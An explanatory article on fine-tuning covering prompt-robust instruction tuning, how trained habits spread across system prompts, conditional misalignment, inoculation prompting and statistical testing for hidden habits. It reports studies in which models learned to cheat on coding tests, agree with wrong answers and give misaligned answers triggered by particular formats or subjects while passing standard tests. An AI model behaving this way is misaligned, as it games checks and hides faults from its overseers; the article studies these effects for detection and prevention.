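1. Ten language models write instructions for the task, some based on hand-written examples and some from scratch.
2. A random split sets aside 50 of the instructions for testing and leaves 400 for training.
3. The training program picks one of the 400 at random and puts it in the prompt with each example.
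4. After a few training steps (four in the default setting), it picks another instruction, and it continues in this way for three passes through the data.

The loss is now an average over many wordings, so a model that does well only after one particular phrase has a high loss on most steps. This pushes the model to rely on the question itself. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

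| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One hand-written instruction | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One instruction chosen by an optimiser | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| Varied instructions | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

Searching for the best single instruction helped a little, but varying the instruction helped much more. In most cases, only about ten good instructions gave nearly the full benefit. The result may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the same ten models wrote both the training instructions and the 50 test instructions. Instructions that users write in a hurry, with missing context and typos, could be harder. All five tests also had fixed answer options, as Choi's tasks did.

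### Contrastive instruction tuning

PAFT changes only the prompts. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) also changed the loss to directly reward a model for treating paraphrases alike. They started with Alpaca, an early chat model, and 25 datasets from the FLAN collection, which has ten hand-written instruction templates per dataset.

Each training example has a partner with the same input and the same answer but a differently worded instruction. The other examples in the batch have the same instruction with a different input and answer. For each example, the program takes the list of numbers that the model computes at the last token, written h, and measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical. The added loss for example i is

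$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_{ij}^-)/\tau}}$$

where h⁺ belongs to the paraphrased partner, each h⁻ belongs to an example with a different input, and τ is a constant, here 0.05. Suppose there is only one other example in the batch. If the similarity is 0.7 with the paraphrase and 0.8 with the other example, the loss is 2.13, because the shared wording outweighs the shared content. If the similarity with the paraphrase rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.13. The program adds this to the usual loss on the answer tokens, with a weight that keeps the two at a comparable size.

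Comparing against examples from other tasks would be too easy, because the model already represents them very differently. Yan and colleagues found that with such comparisons, the contrastive loss dropped quickly but robustness barely improved.

They tested the model on ten language-understanding datasets with unfamiliar instructions, some clean and others with typing errors, substituted words, random characters at the end or different phrasing. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher on average than after ordinary training on the same data. The improvement in consistency varied a lot by task. The standard deviation across instructions fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and from 9.2 to 3.9 for judging grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

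Ordinary training on the same varied instructions raised accuracy on clean instructions from 52.0% to 69.2%, and the contrastive loss raised it further to 71.1%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the contrastive loss. The test included only kinds of task that were also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with unfamiliar tasks.

### Varying what the instruction asks for

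PAFT and contrastive tuning both train a model to give the same answer when the wording changes. That doesn't help with the Sokoban failure, where the answer should have changed. Lin and colleagues fixed this by drawing four random words for each training example, stating in the prompt which direction each word stood for, and using those words in the answer. The model could no longer lower its loss by learning four fixed words, so it had to use the ones in the prompt.

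The model did much better on instructions it had not seen and still did well on the original instruction. Its success rate also fell sharply under the misleading scoring, which accepted only the old words when the prompt asked for new ones, as it should if the model was following its prompt. In the card game, training with several values for the face cards had the same effect.

For chat data, this suggests including many wordings of the same request, along with nearly identical prompts that need different answers. For example, ten phrasings of a request for a summary might all be paired with the same summary, and a version that adds "in one sentence" with a much shorter one. Lin and colleagues tested only puzzles and note that their findings may not hold for open-ended writing, so this suggestion is an extrapolation.

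### Choosing a single instruction

When developers need a fixed instruction, perhaps because their product always sends the same one, its wording can still affect what the model does outside the task. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, fine-tuned models on one task at a time with an original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of it. Scores on that task were almost the same for all 21 versions, but scores on a task the model had learned earlier and on tasks it had never seen varied widely.

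In one case, the instructions were two ways of asking for a summary of an Amazon review. Compared with the original instruction, one lowered the score on the earlier task by 65% and on an unseen task by 55%. The other raised those scores by 91% and 52%, respectively. These are relative changes, which look large when the starting scores are low, but a developer who tested only the summaries would not have noticed them.

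Shi and colleagues then tested ten measures for predicting which wordings would work better. The most reliable was the model's loss on the example answers before training. Wordings with a lower starting loss tended to cause less forgetting and better results on new tasks. Similarly, Harada and colleagues found that datasets with lower perplexity under the original model produce larger gains. A developer can therefore write a couple of dozen paraphrases, compute the loss with each one on a sample of the data, and train with the one that gives the lowest loss. Computing the loss requires no weight updates, so it takes little compute compared with the training run.

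## When a habit stays with its training prompt and when it spreads

When the training data uses a fixed system prompt, a habit learned under it may or may not spread to other prompts. A model that learned to end its answers with a question might do so only under the training prompt, so a test without that prompt would miss the habit. Or it might do so under every prompt, including in another product whose developer wants plain answers. As with different wordings of an instruction, the training loss doesn't show which will happen.

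### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case in a commercial chatbot and explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

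Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in responses given under the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this setting, which put a system prompt before the conversation asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under the Nerdy prompt as in other responses.

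The habit began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI later compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the rewarded words rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit. The model produces more answers with the rewarded words, some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and training on them makes the words even more probable. When an SFT example contains "goblin", predicting it lowers the loss whether or not the word suits the question. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and identified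 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

So SFT didn't start the habit, and it's unclear how much it helped the habit spread, because OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reused answers. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if the habit had spread through the data. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may also have contributed.

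OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

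The case combines both failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that goblin mentions rose from 8% to 16% of answers under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1% to 0.2% elsewhere. Ordinary users would see twice as many goblins as before, but mentions would still be 80 times more common under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also notes that no drop in a test score or jump in a training metric pointed to the problem.

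### Measuring how far a habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what determines how far a habit spreads, using goblins as one of their test cases. They define the narrowness of a habit as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts:

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

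Here B(s; s_tr) is how often a model trained under system prompt s_tr shows the behaviour when tested under prompt s. S is the set of other test prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour.

For example, after Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant," it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. With three other training prompts, the habit stayed almost entirely with the training prompt, averaging 63.8% under that prompt and 0.4% under others.

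Narrowness can be misleading without the two rates. A low value can mean that the habit is everywhere or that the model barely has it. In the invented goblin figures above, narrowness would rise from 7.9 to 15.8 points even though goblins had become twice as common in ordinary answers.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four habits: mentioning goblins, keeping reasoning short, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. They trained each model on each habit separately with each of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models, and tested each of these under its own training prompt and the others. The system prompts ranged from generic ones to characters such as a merchant, an angel and an echo of extinct societies.

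### The default persona

Their explanation is that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no system prompt, and that this persona also influences the model's answers when a system prompt assigns it another role. On this account, a habit spreads when the training prompt evokes something close to the default, because fine-tuning then changes the part that all roles share. When the prompt evokes a distant character, fine-tuning mainly changes that character.

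To test this, Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between each system prompt and the default before any fine-tuning:

1. They put the system prompt before 10,000 web texts.
2. For each text, they recorded the list of numbers that the model computes at the last input token, and averaged these lists.
3. They did the same without a system prompt.
4. They took 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, over a group of middle layers.

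Habits learned under more distant prompts were narrower. Averaged over the four habits, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves roughly half of the variation in narrowness unexplained for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. Rank correlations, which give less weight to outlying prompts, were 0.60 and 0.47. Distance therefore helps predict which of several prompts will give the narrower habit, but it is a poor predictor of how far a particular habit will spread.

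In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested which part of the input habits depended on. They ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its internal values at one layer with the original model's, either at the tokens of the system prompt or at the template's markers that open the assistant's turn. Narrow habits depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the markers. In one model that had learned to cheat on coding tests under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the values at the markers in a single layer lowered the cheating rate from 72% to 46%. These markers occur in every conversation, so a habit that depends on them can appear under any system prompt.

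### What happens when the distance changes

A correlation could have other causes. For example, distant prompts may also be unusual or long. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distance before teaching the habit. They took a playful-mentor prompt from the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and fine-tuned a model under it to reproduce the answers the model would give to web texts without a system prompt. Then they taught the model each habit under the same prompt. The table compares this first stage with other versions of it. The last three columns give narrowness in percentage points.

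| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Agreeing with wrong answers | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor learns default answers | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor learns an amnesiac's answers | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Echo learns an amnesiac's answers | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the playful mentor close to the default made all three habits spread more. The last row is a control in which the extra training involved neither the playful mentor nor the default and left the distance almost unchanged. Even so, narrowness fell by 9 points for one habit and rose by 7.5 for another, so any extra training could have caused changes of that size. The drops of 20 and 19 points in the second row are convincing, but the drop of 11 points for goblins is less so.

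Earlier training on a task can also make later habits spread. When the model first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt and then learned to agree with wrong answers under different prompts, the narrowness of the second habit was 7.4 points instead of 20.7. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of that fall is unsurprising, because the first stage had already put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts. But the second stage raised this to 68.0%, whereas the same training without a first stage put goblins into only 0.4% of those answers.

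Most chat data comes with a generic system prompt or none. If the account is right, padding, unwarranted certainty and other faults in the example answers spread most widely under these conditions. Developers also train in several stages, so a habit that would have stayed with one persona in a fresh model may spread in a model with a longer training history.

### Confining a habit to its prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit from spreading, which they call persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a penalty when the model's answers without a system prompt move away from those of the original model:

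$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual training loss under the training prompt. In the second term, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and s_∅ is the default of no added system prompt. A simpler version, called replay, has the original model answer prompts without a system prompt and adds these answers to the training data.

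Both models were trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the kind of prompt from which habits spread easily. Each cell gives the habit's rate under the training prompt, followed by its average rate under other prompts.

| Model and method | Goblins | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 56.0% / 39.4% | 69.0% / 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 61.0% / 4.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% |
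| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7% / 4.0% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary SFT | 60.1% / 50.5% | 87.9% / 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 64.0% / 6.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7% / 5.4% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

The penalty applied only without a system prompt, but the habit also became rare under system prompts other than the training prompt. Under the training prompt, it remained about as frequent as before. This is useful when the developer wants the behaviour in one product and not in others, but it doesn't help users who receive the training prompt. It also makes an unwanted habit easier to miss, because the habit now appears much less often in tests without that prompt.

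In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty removed cheating under the training prompt as well. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the test prompt, and the penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced the cheat in the first place, so the reward had little to reinforce. In SFT, the examples contain the habit regardless of what the model would have done on its own.

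Zhao and colleagues tested only contexts set by a fixed system prompt. They leave open whether the same relationship holds when context builds up over several turns or comes from the user's framing or an attached document. They also note that the relationship's strength varied between habits.

### When clean tests hide a conditional habit

Replay mixes answers that have the habit with answers that don't. Ordinary chat datasets do the same when only some of their sources share a fault. Suppose 20% of the examples open with flattery, all of them from a source with its own format, and the other 80% open plainly. If the model ignores the format, it does best by giving a flattering opening a probability of 0.2 everywhere, with an average loss of 0.50 nats on that choice. If it uses the format to tell the examples apart, this loss can fall almost to zero. Diluting the bad examples therefore makes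 flattery rarer in general, but it also lets a model lower its loss by learning when to flatter.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this with a more serious fault in *Conditional misalignment*. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code without a warning, also gives malicious or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, then tested it on eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in any mixture with up to 90% insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3% were misaligned even though only a fifth of the training data was insecure code.

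They call this conditional misalignment. Subject matter can have the same effect as format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful recipes for fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes for other food. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, some of its answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of its answers to one question.

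Training on good examples afterwards left much less misalignment. GPT-4o was first trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. It then looked aligned in standard tests and kept its score on a test of truthfulness. Under the coding system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 for each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and all ten were to the same two questions. The original model gave none. The later training evidently removed most of the misalignment both with and without the prompt, and the standard test missed most of what remained. The mixing experiment is much stronger evidence that a clean test result can hide a common failure.

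### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses this conditional learning. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, leaves the example answers unchanged, and removes the instruction when the model is deployed. The developer hopes the model will learn to show the trait only when given the instruction, and will apply everything else it learns from the answers with or without it.

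Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both in ordinary conversation too. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals, while the Spanish still spread.

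Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, and training pushes less on tokens the model already expects. The push on a token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the model would start an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.95, the push shrinks to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capital letters less surprising, so the model still has to learn those.

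Two further results fit this explanation. A control instruction that closely resembled an effective one but left out the unwanted trait didn't work. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character who writes in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on faults that could plausibly occur in real data, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high scores, so a model could lower its loss by looking for mentions of ambience instead of judging the review. Training with an instruction to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to this shortcut. In another experiment, they trained a model only on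 code written to pass the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote better solutions after training than before.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the fault before training, since the stronger ones tended to inoculate better. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The exception was a pretrained model that didn't follow the instructions at all. Small changes in wording can still matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against agreeing with wrong answers far better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

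The main limitation is that the developer has to know about the fault in advance, which is often realistic for verbosity. If a dataset's answers are padded, the developer could add a request for long, repetitive answers to the training prompts and leave it out when the model is in use, though neither team tested this on padding. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, adding instructions that request a fault to data without that fault did not significantly harm task performance, but it reduced instruction following in one of the two settings where they measured it.

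### How the suppressed trait comes back

An inoculated model has still learned the trait, and Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt could bring it out again fairly easily. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after inoculated training on harmful advice. With an empty system prompt, 1.2% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 48.1% when the inoculation instruction was put back.

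Few users would send that instruction, but harmless prompts can have the same effect, which is a more serious objection. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation instruction and found that it could give misaligned answers when the system prompt only asked it to be honest or truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

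In a second experiment, the unwanted trait was a harmful persona. Without inoculation, models adopted it in 31% of answers to a question about their name. With inoculation, the rate fell to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs, but it was close to 100% when the inoculation instruction was present. Instructions that meant the opposite but shared some of its words also brought the persona back. With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar prompts brought it back. Because the two results differ so much, Dubiński and colleagues present them as examples of what can happen.

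The source of the example answers also matters. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation instruction led it to give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on its own answers (on-policy data) also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the writer's reasoning in the examples reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% for examples from a model that hadn't reasoned.

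The text of a prompt is a poor guide to whether the prompt will bring a trait back. Kwon and colleagues measured how closely various prompts matched the inoculation instruction in wording and meaning, and how closely the model's internal values under each prompt matched those in training. For misalignment in the 7B model, the rank correlation with how strongly the trait returned was 0.67 for text similarity and 0.89 for similarity of internal values. For capital letters, the correlations were −0.24 and 0.90. These are correlations from one model family, but they support the idea that a habit depends on the state a prompt puts the model in. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer variant of inoculation that uses an invented token, with effects that varied widely between training runs.

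Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, question whether inoculation prompting always works because it names the trait. Training can make a behaviour depend on any fixed text in the prompts, even if the developer wants to keep that behaviour. In some of their experiments, training with irrelevant statements in the prompts, such as a fact about a metal, also suppressed traits once those statements were removed. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant statements made the traits spread more.

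Riché and Warncke then replaced the single inoculation instruction with thousands of rewordings, so that no fixed phrase could serve as a cue. This often restored the wanted trait, but in most of their experiments the unwanted trait also came back. They conclude that part of the reported benefit can come from changing the prompt between training and testing, though they couldn't determine how much. They used fairly weak models and one training run per result, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

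Results in reinforcement learning are also mixed. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in training on the company's production tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' much smaller experiment, inoculation lowered cheating without a system prompt from 41.8% to 23.3%, though results varied widely between runs. The reduction was smaller under the other prompts. Inoculation may therefore be a reasonable way to reduce a known fault, but a low rate of the fault under the usual prompt is weak evidence that it is gone.

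### What predicts whether a habit stays or spreads

To predict whether a habit will spread, it is probably best to check first whether anything in the prompts separates the examples that have the habit from those that don't. If every answer in a dataset ends with an offer of help, whatever the format or subject, the offers aren't linked to any particular kind of prompt, and the model will probably make them everywhere. If only the answers from one source end this way, and that source has a recognisable format, the offers are likely to appear mainly under prompts that resemble it.

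This would also explain why adding clean answers is a remedy in one study and a hazard in another. Replay, used by Zhao and colleagues, and mixing, used by Dubiński and colleagues, both add ordinary answers under ordinary prompts and leave a habit that depends on context. That suited Zhao and colleagues, who wanted to confine the goblins to one prompt, but a developer trying to remove a fault entirely would be worse off mistakenly believing it was gone.

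When all the examples share one system prompt, the data has no such contrast, and a more useful guide to whether a habit will spread is how far the prompt is from the model's default persona. Habits are more likely to spread from a generic assistant prompt than from one describing an unusual character. Earlier training can weaken this pattern, and the correlations are too weak to replace testing. Varying the wording of the training prompts, which is recommended for making a model steadier, should also make its habits less dependent on any one phrase. This helps only if the example answers are good, because Riché and Warncke's rewordings often let unwanted traits spread along with the wanted ones.

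### From implanted habits to accidental ones

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers deliberately put the habit into the data. Every goblin answer in Zhao and colleagues' training set contained the word, because the researchers discarded any that didn't. An accidental habit might occur in 3% of examples, in varying forms, and be diluted by millions of tokens from other sources. The rates above are therefore weak evidence of how often an accidental habit will appear. The researchers also used mostly small models and, in most experiments, trained them on a single task.

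The kind of habit also affects whether it spreads. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well when pretraining has already linked the narrow behaviour strongly to malice. Padding an answer isn't linked to malice, so results on misalignment may exaggerate how easily an unrelated prompt can bring padding back. Zhao and colleagues' experiments on short reasoning and on agreement with users are closer to ordinary chat habits, although they too taught a single behaviour through uniform examples.

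The direction of the results should carry over to accidental habits better than their size. Learning an accidental pattern lowers the loss in the same way as learning an implanted one, and real datasets do combine sources with different formats and faults. In the goblin case, which nobody planned, the habit was also concentrated under one prompt and appeared under others. But that is only one case, and it began with a reward rather than human-written examples. Accidental habits are also harder to measure because nobody knows in advance what to count. OpenAI included goblins in its first check only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be included.

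## How to detect habits that the loss does not show

A developer who already suspects a habit can detect it fairly simply by asking the models from before and after fine-tuning the same questions, under many kinds of prompt, and counting how often each model shows the habit. Finding an unsuspected habit takes other tools. Researchers have built several since 2025 but have tested them mostly on behaviours they planted themselves.

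### A grid of test prompts

The basic test has five steps:

1. Save the model exactly as it was before fine-tuning.
2. Build a grid of prompts that varies the source of the questions, their wording, the template, the system prompt and the number of turns.
3. Sample answers from both models in every cell of the grid, with the settings the product will use.
4. Measure the suspected habits in each cell.
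5. Compare how much each habit changed in cells that match the training data with how much it changed elsewhere.

Without a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning, a developer can't tell a habit that fine-tuning taught from one the model already had. If that copy can't yet answer questions, a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning makes a better baseline. The table shows a possible grid for an invented support assistant.

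| Feature | As in training | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | held-out examples from the dataset | logged user requests; questions that staff write from scratch |
| Wording | the dataset's usual phrasing | short and informal; long and formal |
| Template | the training template | another common template |
| System prompt | the training system prompt | none; a generic assistant; an unusual character |
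| Turns | one | the same request after two earlier exchanges |

Testing all 144 combinations with 100 questions each on two models requires 28,800 answers. Changing one feature at a time from the training condition requires only ten combinations and 2,000 answers, but it misses any habit that depends on two unfamiliar features at once. Adding twenty random combinations to those ten is a reasonable compromise and brings the total to 6,000 answers.

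Every cell should use the same questions where possible, so that differences between cells reflect the prompt and not the subject. Changing the source is the exception, because it changes the questions too. The tester should also read the final string that reaches the model, because some templates insert a default when the developer leaves the system prompt empty.

### What to measure in each cell

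Average response length is a poor measure of verbosity because it counts padding and useful content alike. On questions with checkable answers, the tester can compare token counts on only those that the old and new models both answer correctly. If the median answer to these questions grows from 40 to 95 tokens, the extra 55 tokens did not improve correctness. The tester should report overall accuracy too, because longer answers may have helped on questions that only the new model gets right. For open-ended questions, a length-controlled win rate serves a similar purpose.

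Unrequested summaries are easier to count. An evaluator can measure the share of answers that end by restating their own content when the user didn't ask for a summary. Offers of further help, repeated caveats and restatements of the question can each be counted separately.

To detect overconfidence, the tester asks both models to state their confidence in each answer and compares their accuracy at each confidence level. To detect unsupported claims, the tester asks questions that have no answer, such as when the library opened in a town that doesn't exist, and counts any specific year as a fault. These questions should be mixed with answerable ones, because otherwise a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

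Prompt habits are measured by how much any of these figures changes when the same question comes with a different prompt. Narrowness is one such change, and it is reported with its two rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on answers that often end with a summary, and every example uses the same system prompt. The invented figures below show the share of answers that end with a summary the user didn't request.

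| Test prompts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the training system prompt | 6% | 60% | +54 points |
| Without it | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| Average, with the system prompt on a tenth of prompts | 5.1% | 13.2% | +8.1 points |

After training, the model adds a summary to 60% of its answers when the product's system prompt is present and to 8% when it is not. Because only 10% of the test prompts include the system prompt, the average is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 8% = 13.2%. A developer who saw only the average could mistake a strong habit in that product for a mild habit everywhere. The average also depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. The same model would average 34% if half of the prompts included the system prompt.

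The gap was one point before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added 51 of the 52 points. The developer can find which part of the system prompt acts as the cue by removing one sentence at a time and counting again.

Counting errors can distort the measured gap between answers with and without the system prompt. A text search will find "In summary" but miss a closing paragraph that repeats the answer in other words, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge detects 90% of the summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the answers without one. If the true rates are 60% with the system prompt and 8% without it, the measured rates would be 56% and 11.8%, which shrinks the gap from 52 points to about 44.

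A judge's errors are worse when they differ between conditions, because they can then create a gap where none exists. The judge should therefore see neither the system prompt nor the model's name, and a person should check its labels by labeling a sample of answers from each condition. Length and style also bias judges, so a narrow question ("does the last paragraph repeat earlier content?") is safer than asking for an overall grade.

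*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A text search found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview version's. A judge model compared pairs of answers to other prompts and found a difference in table use in 11.4% of them. The two methods agree fairly well, although tables are much easier to recognise than padding.

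### How many answers are enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share r of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers, a tester needs at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 answers, which rounds up to 299. A 5% behaviour needs 59 answers and a 0.1% behaviour needs 2,995. If 299 answers contain no example, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

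A tester needs this many answers for each cell in which the habit might occur. If the tester spreads 300 answers evenly over ten cells, and the habit appears in 1% of answers in only one cell, the tester has a 26% chance of seeing it in that cell's 30 answers.

The answers must also be independent. A tester learns much less from 30 answers to each of ten questions than from one answer to each of 300. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, all ten misaligned answers came from the same two questions. A tester who left those two out would have found no misaligned answers, however many they sampled.

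### Paired resampling

In the worked example, the 54-point change is far too large to be chance with any reasonable number of questions, but the 3-point change could be chance. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between 5% and 8% is about 2.5 points if the tester treats the two sets of answers as independent.

Because both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that each model's answer lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens across 200 questions, and that the two models' lengths have a correlation of 0.9, since hard questions get long answers from both. The new model's answers are 20 tokens longer on average. If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard error of the average difference is 20 tokens, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With the pairing, the standard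 error is 6.3 tokens, and the difference is more than three standard errors from zero.

Paired resampling, also called the paired bootstrap, gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution:

1. For each question, compute the difference between the new model's answer and the old model's.
2. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
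3. Average the differences for the questions drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The test of the gap between two system prompts treats all four answers to a question, two from each model, as one unit. If a model gave several answers to a question in one cell, those all belong to the same unit. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

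The interval covers uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the training run. A model trained on the same data with a different random seed might learn the habit to a different degree, and the only way to measure that variation is to repeat the training.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A grid with ten cells and six measures makes 60 comparisons. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, a 5% significance threshold would still produce three false positives on average. If the comparisons were also independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 95%.

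The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00083 here. Only about eight of 10,000 resamples would lie beyond such a threshold, so the tester needs perhaps 100,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

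where m is the number of comparisons and q is the share of false findings the tester will accept on average. With 60 comparisons and q = 5%, reporting five changes requires the fifth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0042. This is a sensible choice for a first search, where one false lead costs little and a missed habit may cost a lot.

Confirming each finding on new prompts is simpler and often more convincing. Kempf and colleagues looked for differences between models on 1,000 prompts, then tested each difference on 500 other prompts.

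### Prompts that the grid leaves out

No finite grid covers every prompt. Five features with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and collecting 299 answers to each would take about 30 million answers. Real prompts also differ in subject, language, attached documents and much else. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, and few testers would have thought to mention the sea when checking it.

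Kempf and colleagues studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations, and they found that few of those prompts could have brought it out. Testing on real requests gives a good idea of what most users will see, but it can miss a habit that appears only under certain conditions.

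### Searching the outputs without a list of suspects

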